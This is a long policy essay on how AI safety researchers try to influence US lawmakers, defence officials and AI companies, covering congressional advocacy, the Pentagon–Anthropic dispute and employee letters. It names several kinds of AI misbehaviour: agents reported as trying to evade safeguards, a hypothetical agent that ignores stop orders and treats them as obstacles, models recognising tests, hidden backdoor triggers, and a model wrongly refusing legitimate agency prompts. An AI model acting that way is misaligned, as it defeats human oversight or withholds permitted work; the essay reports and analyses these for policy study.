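Akash Wasil tried something similar in Congress in May and June 2023, while working with the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. He described it in an online conversation, *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath. He first consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. Most were unsure, and one prominent person told him not to do it. He had 50 to 70 meetings with staffers, mostly junior and mid-level. Afterwards he heard rumours that he had acted unilaterally, and he wished he had written down his reasons and shared them in advance.

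Wasil had expected people to laugh at the idea of extinction, but few did. Many staffers were glad somebody else was working on it but had no intention of doing so themselves. Only about a tenth of the offices were considering leading on a bill or playing a large part in one. Many staffers asked Wasil whether he had draft legislation, but he had only a response to a government consultation, which ran to more than 20 pages.

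Wasil met about four staffers, three Democrats and a Republican, who cared a lot about extinction risk and could help to move a bill. He thinks these contacts were most of what the trip achieved. They represent well under a tenth of his meetings, compared with ControlAI's one in three, but the two figures measure different things, because signing a statement is much easier than working on a bill and a staffer can't commit a member of Congress to either. Wasil had mentioned loss of control as one item in a longer list of dangers, and said he would probably emphasise it more if he did it again.

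CAIP, which Wasil helped to set up, went further and wrote a model law. It started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience, and it never had more than ten employees. In under two years it held 406 meetings with congressional offices. It published the model law in April 2024 and a revised version a year later. The law would require private audits of the most advanced AI systems. A small government office would check the audits and could block a system's release, and the government would have emergency powers against a system that was escaping control.

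According to Green-Lowe, three offices accepted CAIP's changes to their own AI bills, but none of those bills passed. CAIP was also the only organisation listed as endorsing a bill to spend $5 million on customer checks for companies that sell synthetic DNA. Others in Washington probably approved of the bill, but apparently nobody else had written in to support it.

Green-Lowe also found a limit to plain speaking. When his team raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, staffers gave them "blank stares" and soon ended the meeting. When they talked about compulsory audits, they were invited back to meet more senior people. ControlAI's statement asked only for regulation, and its call for a ban came later, so its experience conflicts with Green-Lowe's less than it appears to. Both groups described the worst outcome openly but differed over how large a remedy to ask for, and when.

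### Three researchers for every advocate

In May 2025 Green-Lowe, writing as Mass_Driver, estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. García Martínez reports that Green-Lowe thought this ratio was backwards and that advocacy should be the field's central activity, because the main problem is AI developers' bad incentives and research alone does not change them. For comparison, Green-Lowe counted 299 federal lobbyists employed by Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024.

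The lobbying figures make it plausible that advocates are scarce, although many of those 299 people presumably worked on tax, antitrust and other matters. The figures don't establish the right ratio of advocates to researchers, which depends on how much one more of each would achieve. Green-Lowe had no measurement of either, and he was raising money for an advocacy group at the time. García Martínez, who quotes him with approval, would not put much weight on the ratio and thinks that advocacy needs more people and money.

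Green-Lowe announced that CAIP's usual donors had declined to keep funding it and that it would have to close within 30 days unless others stepped in. It appears to have closed later in 2025. He blamed a movement that, he said, systematically underfunded advocacy. The donors may have disagreed, since CAIP could not point to a law it had helped pass. Green-Lowe answered that Congress had passed almost nothing in those years, and that the group's proposals and contacts would become useful after a disaster or near miss changed lawmakers' minds.

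### Public warnings from 2023 to 2026

The statement that García Martínez hands to parliamentarians, which came from the Center for AI Safety in May 2023, says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Wasil helped to draft it and expected it to have little effect, because an open letter calling for a pause had already come out. He now thinks it mattered more than a hundred times as much as many other things he has done.

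The statement gives no date and proposes no policy. That surely made it easier for the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to sign, but it also gave lawmakers nothing to vote on. Green-Lowe thinks Congress was alarmed enough to act in the spring of 2023 (in Kingdon's terms, a policy window was open), but that people worried about AI had no concrete policy to offer (the policy stream was empty) and no network to push one.

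On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. In posts that Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If so, officials have been hearing the kind of inconsistent message that García Martínez warns against.

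Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on controlling future AI systems, publicly agreed with Coxon's warning within minutes, according to Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?*. He put the risk of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best and that the risk from present models was low. Because Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, the warning was harder to dismiss as the grievance of a former employee like Coxon.

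### What Congress did next

Lawmakers responded within days. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* describes a broader reaction than the one to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, including statements from members who seldom take part in debates about AI. Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the committee that allocates federal spending, called for new rules. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of the House. On 9 September Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, sent his own letter about reports that OpenAI's agents had tried to evade safeguards beyond that incident.

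The following week ten representatives, three of them Republicans, asked House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that they based the request on incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. Their letter was dated the day after President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax". The House then left early for a recess that lasted until after the midterm elections.

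Staffers had given Green-Lowe's team blank stares when it raised a ban, but on 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version a day later. The House bill would stop work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. People who recklessly broke some of the bill's provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Both versions went to committees.

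On 19 November the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran launched the House's AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which they co-chair. Moran had posted after Coxon's resignation that Congress could not ignore the realities of AI. Another 26 members joined as founders, including seven Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, calls the Republicans' participation notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. Three of the seven represent Utah, where a Republican had proposed a state bill that the White House criticised in February.

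The caucus is an informal group that cannot advance bills itself, but it plans to endorse bipartisan ones, bring in developers and technical experts to brief members after serious incidents, and connect congressional offices with outside specialists. This will make it easier for researchers to describe loss of control to lawmakers. Its founders include Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, and Obernolte, whose draft bill in June would have overridden some state AI laws for three years. They may not agree on much beyond the need to pay attention.

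### Warnings or incidents

Coxon and Hubinger were not solely responsible for this. Coxon's warning may have revived the Senate bill by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, but work on the bill had already begun. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays a claim that Coxon's resignation "largely" motivated it. That can't be right as it stands, because Thune told Reuters in late July that he had been working on the bill "for quite a while". Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill* reports that the three were near agreement before a dispute with Anthropic held them up. Anthropic wanted companies to have to disclose risks publicly, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains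 momentum on the Hill* (2026) also describes the bill as already in progress, but reports that Coxon's warning had "jolted awake" some lawmakers.

Other measures also began earlier. Six House members from both parties had proposed compulsory audits in July. Newsom signed two California bills on independent checks of AI systems the day after Coxon resigned, but the legislature had already passed them.

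The formal letters mostly concern the incidents. Hawley asked OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and its response, and several lawmakers had sent similar requests in the weeks before Coxon spoke. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), the caucus's founding announcement from Rep. George Whitesides's office, also begins its case with OpenAI's breach and three breaches by Anthropic's models. Only Beyer mentions the warnings from people at the companies, in his own remarks.

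So the incidents would probably have led to inquiries and some legislation without Coxon. The warnings seem to have done more to widen the group of politicians who spoke, and they may have introduced extinction into a debate that had mostly been about hacking. Even these effects are uncertain, because Congress was catching up after a recess, which explains some of the September activity, and OpenAI was lobbying congressional offices for a safety law in the same week. Coxon also used the Hugging Face attack as evidence, and without it he would have had less to support his warning and perhaps a smaller audience.

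### Objections to plain speaking

A common complaint is that alarmed people without a usable request achieve little. A parliamentarian stopped García Martínez halfway through a briefing to ask what they could do, because they didn't want to go home "very aware" and still not know. Wasil's staffers wanted a bill. Coxon's posts offered a general direction more than a specific proposal. They urged other researchers to call for different conditions and suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI might be necessary.

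Advocates have largely accepted this criticism. García Martínez now mentions next steps earlier in the conversation, ControlAI has proposed an independent regulator and licences for training large models, and CAIP had its model law. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, doubts that a strong AI law could survive a presidential veto unless its supporters weakened it badly, so he suggests starting with measures that both parties may like, such as protecting AI models from theft. Congress might also support whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports. But if an advocate warns of human extinction and then asks only for incident reports, a staffer could fairly doubt that the advocate believes the warning. The advocate needs to explain how the small step would make a larger one possible. Green-Lowe did this when he argued that a government could not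 enforce a pause without knowing who owns the advanced chips.

Another worry is that campaigners meet whoever is easiest to meet. In Congress a bill normally goes to a committee, whose chair has great influence over whether it advances. Members with little influence have more time for visitors. Wasil's 50 to 70 meetings led to introductions to two members of Congress. Of García Martínez's introductory briefings, 35% were with members of the House of Lords and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which have little say over AI regulation.

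The advocates reply that influence spreads. ControlAI's early supporters introduced their colleagues, peers questioned ministers about superintelligence, and García Martínez eventually briefed the prime minister's office. CAIP says it routinely met legislative directors and committee lawyers. In September 2026 the Senate bill had about the most powerful backing a bill can have, from a committee chair and the majority leader. But Cruz and Thune will lose those positions when the Democrats take over in January. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdiction. The caucus offers a role to members outside the relevant committees, but it can't get a bill past those committees. Me-too and careful campaigners alike seem to see the objection as a matter of timing, since friendly backbenchers can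 help early on but committee chairs decide the outcome.

Putting dates in warnings creates a different risk. Coxon's most quoted line refers to the end of the decade, and he also told the Wall Street Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us All by 2030*. He said "could" both times, but an official may well remember only the year. If 2028 arrives and nothing terrible has happened, officials may be less willing to believe the next researcher who warns them.

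Ten years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence against Hubinger's estimate. Suppose someone is evenly split between his estimate, treated as exactly 10%, and a sceptic's estimate of zero. The first view gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving the decade and the second gives 100%. After ten safe years, that person should still put the chance that Hubinger was right at 0.45/0.95, or about 47%. Politicians are unlikely to make this calculation. A forecast of extinction also can't gain its author credibility by coming true, because nobody would survive.

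García Martínez advises researchers to say how certain they are and to admit when a question falls outside their expertise. Coxon did some of this on CNN, where he said that current models pose no risk of extinction and that he feared systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them. Researchers could also predict smaller events that officials can check, such as whether agents will break out of a company's tests within a year. Some of those predictions will be wrong too, but staffers could then see how often a researcher is right.

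## The view that researchers should serve defence and security officials' own aims

Some researchers prefer to start with a problem that officials already worry about, rather than ask them to take on a new one such as extinction. Armed forces already pay people to check that equipment works, doesn't go off by accident and stays out of an enemy's control. Researchers who study why AI systems fail to follow instructions, or how an attacker could plant hidden behaviour in them, can offer a defence department help with a problem it already acknowledges.

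US agencies have paid for such work for years. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme on inputs designed to fool AI systems. IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, ran one called TrojAI on finding triggers that an attacker has hidden in a model. Alignment researchers worry about a very similar problem, a model that behaves well until a particular cue appears. Officials did not need to believe in superintelligence to fund either programme.

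The military is also a large customer. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, reports that four American AI companies signed contracts with the Pentagon in July 2025 worth up to $200 million each. A buyer can require a test in a contract without waiting for a new law, and a developer that builds a better stop control for the Pentagon can also sell it to other customers. Some researchers will refuse this work solely because it helps armed forces use AI, much as the work of nuclear weapon safety engineers helped keep an arsenal in service.

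### Where the aims meet

Researchers and defence officials both want AI systems to behave predictably. In May 2026, two federal judges hearing a case about Anthropic's model Claude described the model much as an alignment researcher would. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Gregory Katsas calling it "still unpredictable" and Neomi Rao calling it "a fundamental black box". The judges saw this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude the model.

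Both sides also want AI systems protected against tampering and tested before use. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), cloud companies and the Pentagon run security tests and their own evaluations, with prompts that mimic real work, before a new version of Claude goes into service. Anthropic responds to feedback but doesn't run or supervise the evaluation. Alignment researchers ask for something close to this in civilian settings, where developers often evaluate their own models.

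A clear chain of command also helps both commanders and researchers. Commanders need to know who gave an order and who is responsible for the result, and researchers worried about loss of control want a named person who can stop the system.

### Where the aims part

Speed is a source of conflict between researchers and officers. A researcher may see little harm in running another thousand trials, while an officer whose unit is under attack may feel unable to wait. The officer isn't necessarily being reckless, since an imperfect system may still be better than the one it replaces. But the researcher also cares about what happens when many units depend on the system, and about the habits developers will carry into work on more capable models.

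Even when everyone agrees about a test, officials have good reason to classify the result, because publishing how a military system fails would help an enemy. Other developers then can't learn from the result, and outside scientists can't check it. A researcher may know about a serious flaw in a widely used model and be unable to tell its civilian users.

The hardest conflict is over models that refuse orders, as Representative John McGuire feared one might on "moral" grounds. The reason for the refusal matters. The model may have mistaken a legitimate request for a forbidden one, as happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from staff. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Alignment researchers can help with such errors, because nobody involved wants them.

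If the developer deliberately trained the model to refuse, the developer and the user want different things from it, and better engineering won't resolve that conflict. Alignment researchers disagree about whose wishes the model should follow. A model that obeys every order stays under human control, but it would also obey an officer planning a coup. A model that refuses on its own judgement might stop the coup, but it might also refuse a lawful order that its operators urgently need it to follow.

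Researchers can still help McGuire without settling this question. They can measure refusals and try to ensure that a model that refuses a task reports this at once and hands the task to a person, because quietly doing it badly would be worse for everybody.

### One finding for two readers

The choice of audience changes what a researcher reports. Suppose someone tests an AI agent that plans supply convoys. The researcher runs 500 short tasks and 500 long ones, and orders the agent to stop partway through each. It carries on in five of the short tasks and 25 of the long ones. An abstract for an alignment conference might read like this:

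> We ordered a language-model agent to stop partway through each of 1,000 planning tasks. It kept working in 1% of short tasks and 5% of long ones, and in its written reasoning it often treated the order as an obstacle to finishing. Training that rewards completed tasks may teach models to resist interruption. More capable models may resist in ways that are harder to notice.

For a military test office, the same researcher might write:

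> The agent failed to stop on command in 25 of 500 long tasks and 5 of 500 short ones. After each failure it kept sending instructions to drivers until an operator cut its network access. Units should use it only for short tasks, and with a cut-off that does not depend on the agent. The office should repeat this test on every new version.

The second version keeps the counts and the conditions. It adds the consequence of a failure, which the conference abstract omits, and advice for the office. It leaves out the explanation and the forecast about more capable models, though these were probably the researcher's reasons for running the experiment. The office could follow all the advice without hearing about loss of control.

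The loss also has practical consequences. If the developer trains the next version until it passes, the office may reasonably be satisfied, while the researcher may suspect that the model has learned to recognise the test. The researcher could convey some of this concern by adding one sentence: "We do not know why the agent fails to stop, so a fix for this version may not protect the next one." This would help a test officer decide how much retesting to pay for.

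The office will also want to know what the failure rate means in practice. If each long task has an independent 5% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 20 tasks is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in 1,000, the testers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure, in conditions like those in the field. Developers update Claude by training a new model to replace the old one, rather than patching it like ordinary software, so strictly speaking the testers would have to restart the count with each new model.

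### What US rules ask for

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban these weapons or require a person to approve each shot. It also calls for realistic tests, including against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the commander's limits on time and place should break off or request operator input. Senior officials review most of these weapons before development and again before fielding, though the directive exempts some and allows waivers for urgent military need.

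An alignment researcher could do useful work under almost all of these requirements. But the directive doesn't quantify "appropriate". It is also the department's own policy, so its leaders can rewrite it without Congress.

The Pentagon's current leaders want to move faster on AI. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence (or of war, the title he now uses), issued an AI strategy with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He ordered officials to put permission for "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. So researchers who offer better alignment are offering something that officials have said they can do without for now. To interest them, the work will have to be cheap and quick, or fix a visible failure.

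President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gives researchers a better opportunity. Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chaired a House hearing on AI security, described its main provisions (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). He said that Trump had told the secretaries of the Treasury, Homeland Security and War to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI systems' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary scheme giving the government early access to the most advanced models. Ogles wanted the civilian cybersecurity agency to turn that access into practical guidance and repairs for the companies that run power, water and other critical systems.

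The order creates demand for people who can test models well, but its scope is narrow. A cyber benchmark measures whether a model can break into a network, and officials learn little from it about whether the model would stop when told to. Developers can decline to take part, and scientists without a clearance can't examine the results.

### Superintelligence as a security problem

Some people want defence officials to take on the larger danger too, and they describe it in terms those officials already use. The best-known attempt to do this is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

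Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state close to building superintelligence threatens its rivals, because it could dominate them if it keeps control of the system and would endanger everyone if it loses control. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project. They could spy on it, covertly spoil its training runs, attack it with malware or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The three expect the threat of such sabotage to deter states from trying for sole control of superintelligence, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

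They also propose a nonproliferation policy, under which governments would track advanced chips, protect models from theft and keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. Under a further policy, competitiveness, the United States would strengthen its own position, for example by making more chips at home.

This approach has advantages for persuading officials. It keeps loss of control in the argument, and an official who thinks American developers are careful can still worry about careless ones in China. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker, because a rival can't easily tell how close a training project is to superintelligence, whereas a missile launch is hard to miss. A state might start a war needlessly if it overestimated its rival's progress, and would act too late if it underestimated it. The measures against theft and smuggling look sounder, because they would help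 even if deterrence failed.

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, makes a similar case in Washington. In 2024 he co-wrote a report commissioned by the State Department, which recommended that a new agency control the training of very powerful models. He is now president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Testifying to a House committee on China in June 2025, he supported competition for commercial and military advantage but warned against a race to superintelligence. At the April 2026 roundtable where McGuire spoke, Beall told members that the country could lose its competitive edge in AI if Congress neglected key national security concerns, AP reported.

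Beall's distinction is easy to forget. An official may remember that America must stay ahead but not the part about superintelligence. The argument could then speed up the race it was meant to restrain.

### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much a technical supplier can ask for in return for its help. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the agencies' terms allowed more than the commercial ones did, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon typed into Claude.

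The Pentagon accepted this for about two years. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company one of the $200 million contracts. That autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon asked for permission to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

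Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made much of his case in the terms this view recommends. He told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law wasn't written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

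The Pentagon also had a serious argument for its position. An elected government is responsible for the military's lawful operations, and a commander can't wait for a company's permission in the middle of a battle. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call it in real time to request an exception. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical equipment reserving control over lawful military uses.

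The word "lawful" gives less protection than it seems to. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass review, and Amodei's complaint about surveillance was that the law had fallen behind.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that he had many other vendors, none of which would hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or perhaps use emergency powers to compel it to comply, implying that it was essential to national security.

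Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the designation was announced by Hegseth, who also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures later that month and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Michael had written that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. By the August ruling, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could access a model already in use, and Lin found no evidence that it could. She also noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here". She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished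 Anthropic for publicly criticising it.

In the second case, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas and Rao upheld the other designation on 25 September, with Karen Henderson dissenting. Whereas the California case concerned a law about sabotage by an "adversary", this one concerned a 2018 law about the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the company's motives didn't matter. In the majority's view, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered authorised and necessary.

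McGuire's worry had become part of a federal court's reasoning. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, and on the Pentagon's fear that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths. Henderson thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

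The ruling could affect alignment work well beyond Anthropic, because developers routinely train models to refuse some requests. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority thought Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic couldn't change the model afterwards. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government may now be able to use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

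The courts also disagreed about what had provoked the Pentagon. Lin blamed Anthropic's public criticism. If she is right, a supplier that held the same position quietly might have lost no more than a contract. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit found no causal link between the criticism and the designation, and blamed the failed negotiations. If that is right, Anthropic would have been designated even if it had kept quiet.

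The America First Policy Institute, which backs the Pentagon, has since cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats from advanced models in urging the full appeals court not to rehear the case, according to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

Anthropic asked for that rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The California injunction protects Anthropic from the wider ban, but the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and the work its contractors do for it.

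Even a complete victory would not give Anthropic the conditions it wanted. Lin stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, and the Pentagon had already found others. OpenAI reached a deal within hours of the breakdown. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies for AI on classified systems. A supplier can refuse to take part, and perhaps win protection against punishment for saying why, but Anthropic could decide how the military used AI only as long as the Pentagon didn't object.

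### Employees and Project Maven

Researchers at rival companies supported Anthropic. The Decoder's *Microsoft and rival AI researchers unite to back Anthropic* reports that 37 employees of OpenAI, Google and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a brief to the California court in their personal capacities. They argued that current AI systems make things up, that even their builders can't fully explain their decisions, and that nobody can undo a lethal mistake. They compared using such systems for autonomous killing or mass surveillance with riding a child's tricycle on a motorway. According to Lima-Strong and Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon*, they also said the Pentagon could simply have cancelled the contract and found another company.

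The brief helped Anthropic, though perhaps not in the way its authors most wanted. Lin cited it as evidence that the government's actions would discourage experts from debating the risks of AI. She could find that the government had retaliated without having to decide whether Claude was fit for autonomous weapons.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI also signed an open letter urging their own leaders to refuse the same two uses. Both companies went ahead despite the opposition, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal.

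Google's staff had more success in 2018, when the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse aerial surveillance images. Thousands of employees signed a letter asking Google to leave the business of war, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons.

The victory changed Google more than it changed the Pentagon. Nolan notes that Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work. Google dropped its promise on weapons in February 2025, and a year later it was negotiating the kind of classified work its staff had once opposed. The employees had real power over Google while it needed them more than it needed military contracts, but they never had much over the Pentagon, which could hire other companies.

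If every leading developer had refused the same uses, Hegseth would have had fewer alternatives, which is presumably why the open letter addressed two companies at once. A large technical lead can also strengthen a single company's position. In April 2026, weeks after the ban, the White House was discussing collaboration on Mythos, a new Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. But the government mainly wanted Mythos for cybersecurity, so Anthropic could supply it without allowing either of the uses it had refused.

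## The view that researchers should change policy through the AI companies

Google's staff could not stop Project Maven, but for several years they changed what Google was willing to do. Some alignment researchers conclude that the best way to influence policy is through the companies. An executive can adopt a precaution within a week, while a bill may take years, and officials often consult the companies first. In August 2026 the White House showed its framework for vetting new models to a select group of companies and had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Two months earlier, OpenAI had published a blueprint for a federal AI law in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Markup*).

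The companies also have the most capable models and employ many of the people who understand them. Employees may be training an unreleased model that outside researchers would need permission to study. Once one company shows that a precaution is affordable, its rivals will find it harder to tell legislators that it can't be done.

Researchers who take these jobs also help build the systems that worry them, so whether the jobs are worth taking depends on how often the companies do what the researchers recommend.

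### From research to company policy

Employees can sometimes change their company's position by measuring something. Anthropic's staff studied how much of the company's work Claude was doing, and on 4 June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code. It warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

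An outsider can't tell whether this research changed the executives' minds or gave them figures for something they already believed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been warning about AI for years.

Researchers have more trouble persuading a company when their request would delay a product. A magazine profile shared on Readwise describes the days before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Competitors were rushing out their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion. A safety team needs a very good reason to ask for another two weeks under that kind of pressure.

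### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees have more influence when they act together. The Hill reported that 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, asked the companies in 2024 to stop using agreements that barred criticism over risks. Employees of rival companies also filed the court brief that supported Anthropic against the Pentagon. The largest effort by far was "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

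The short letter says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. It says society may need more time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow them all down together. The signatories ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

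The letter does not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that many of the people he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. The letter does not define the tools. Experts told Nolan that the companies want neutral, government-backed rules that bind all of them at once, and a way to verify that a slowdown is happening.

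The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy of the list saved that day in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows 267 of them, almost a quarter, as anonymous. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (posted as thezvi) reproduces a count by company, based on rough staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Hardly anyone from Elon Musk's AI company seems to have signed.

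Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The employees behind the letter were asking the government for something their employers also wanted, unlike the Google employees who demanded something their employer didn't want in 2018, so the letter is weaker evidence of what staff can force a company to do. The companies' support may have made the letter more useful in Washington, because officials could infer that at least two leading developers would accept some form of pacing.

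The letter's careful wording allowed people who disagree to support it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival requires coordinating to slow down, while his colleague Dean Ball said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Mowshowitz credits three features of the wording: it said "pace" rather than "pause", asked only for preparation, and didn't spell out the danger. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to the last of these, arguing that a reader could take "emerging risks" to mean hacking incidents while a signatory had human extinction in mind. He has a point, because an official could support the letter without learning what frightened the people who signed it.

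The letter's central claim is that no company can slow down alone. Anthropic had already cited this collective action problem in February. Under an older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, developers would all pause when one of their models failed a test for dangerous capabilities. The proposal cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought a developer should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law, a problem that one of the letter's signatories has raised.

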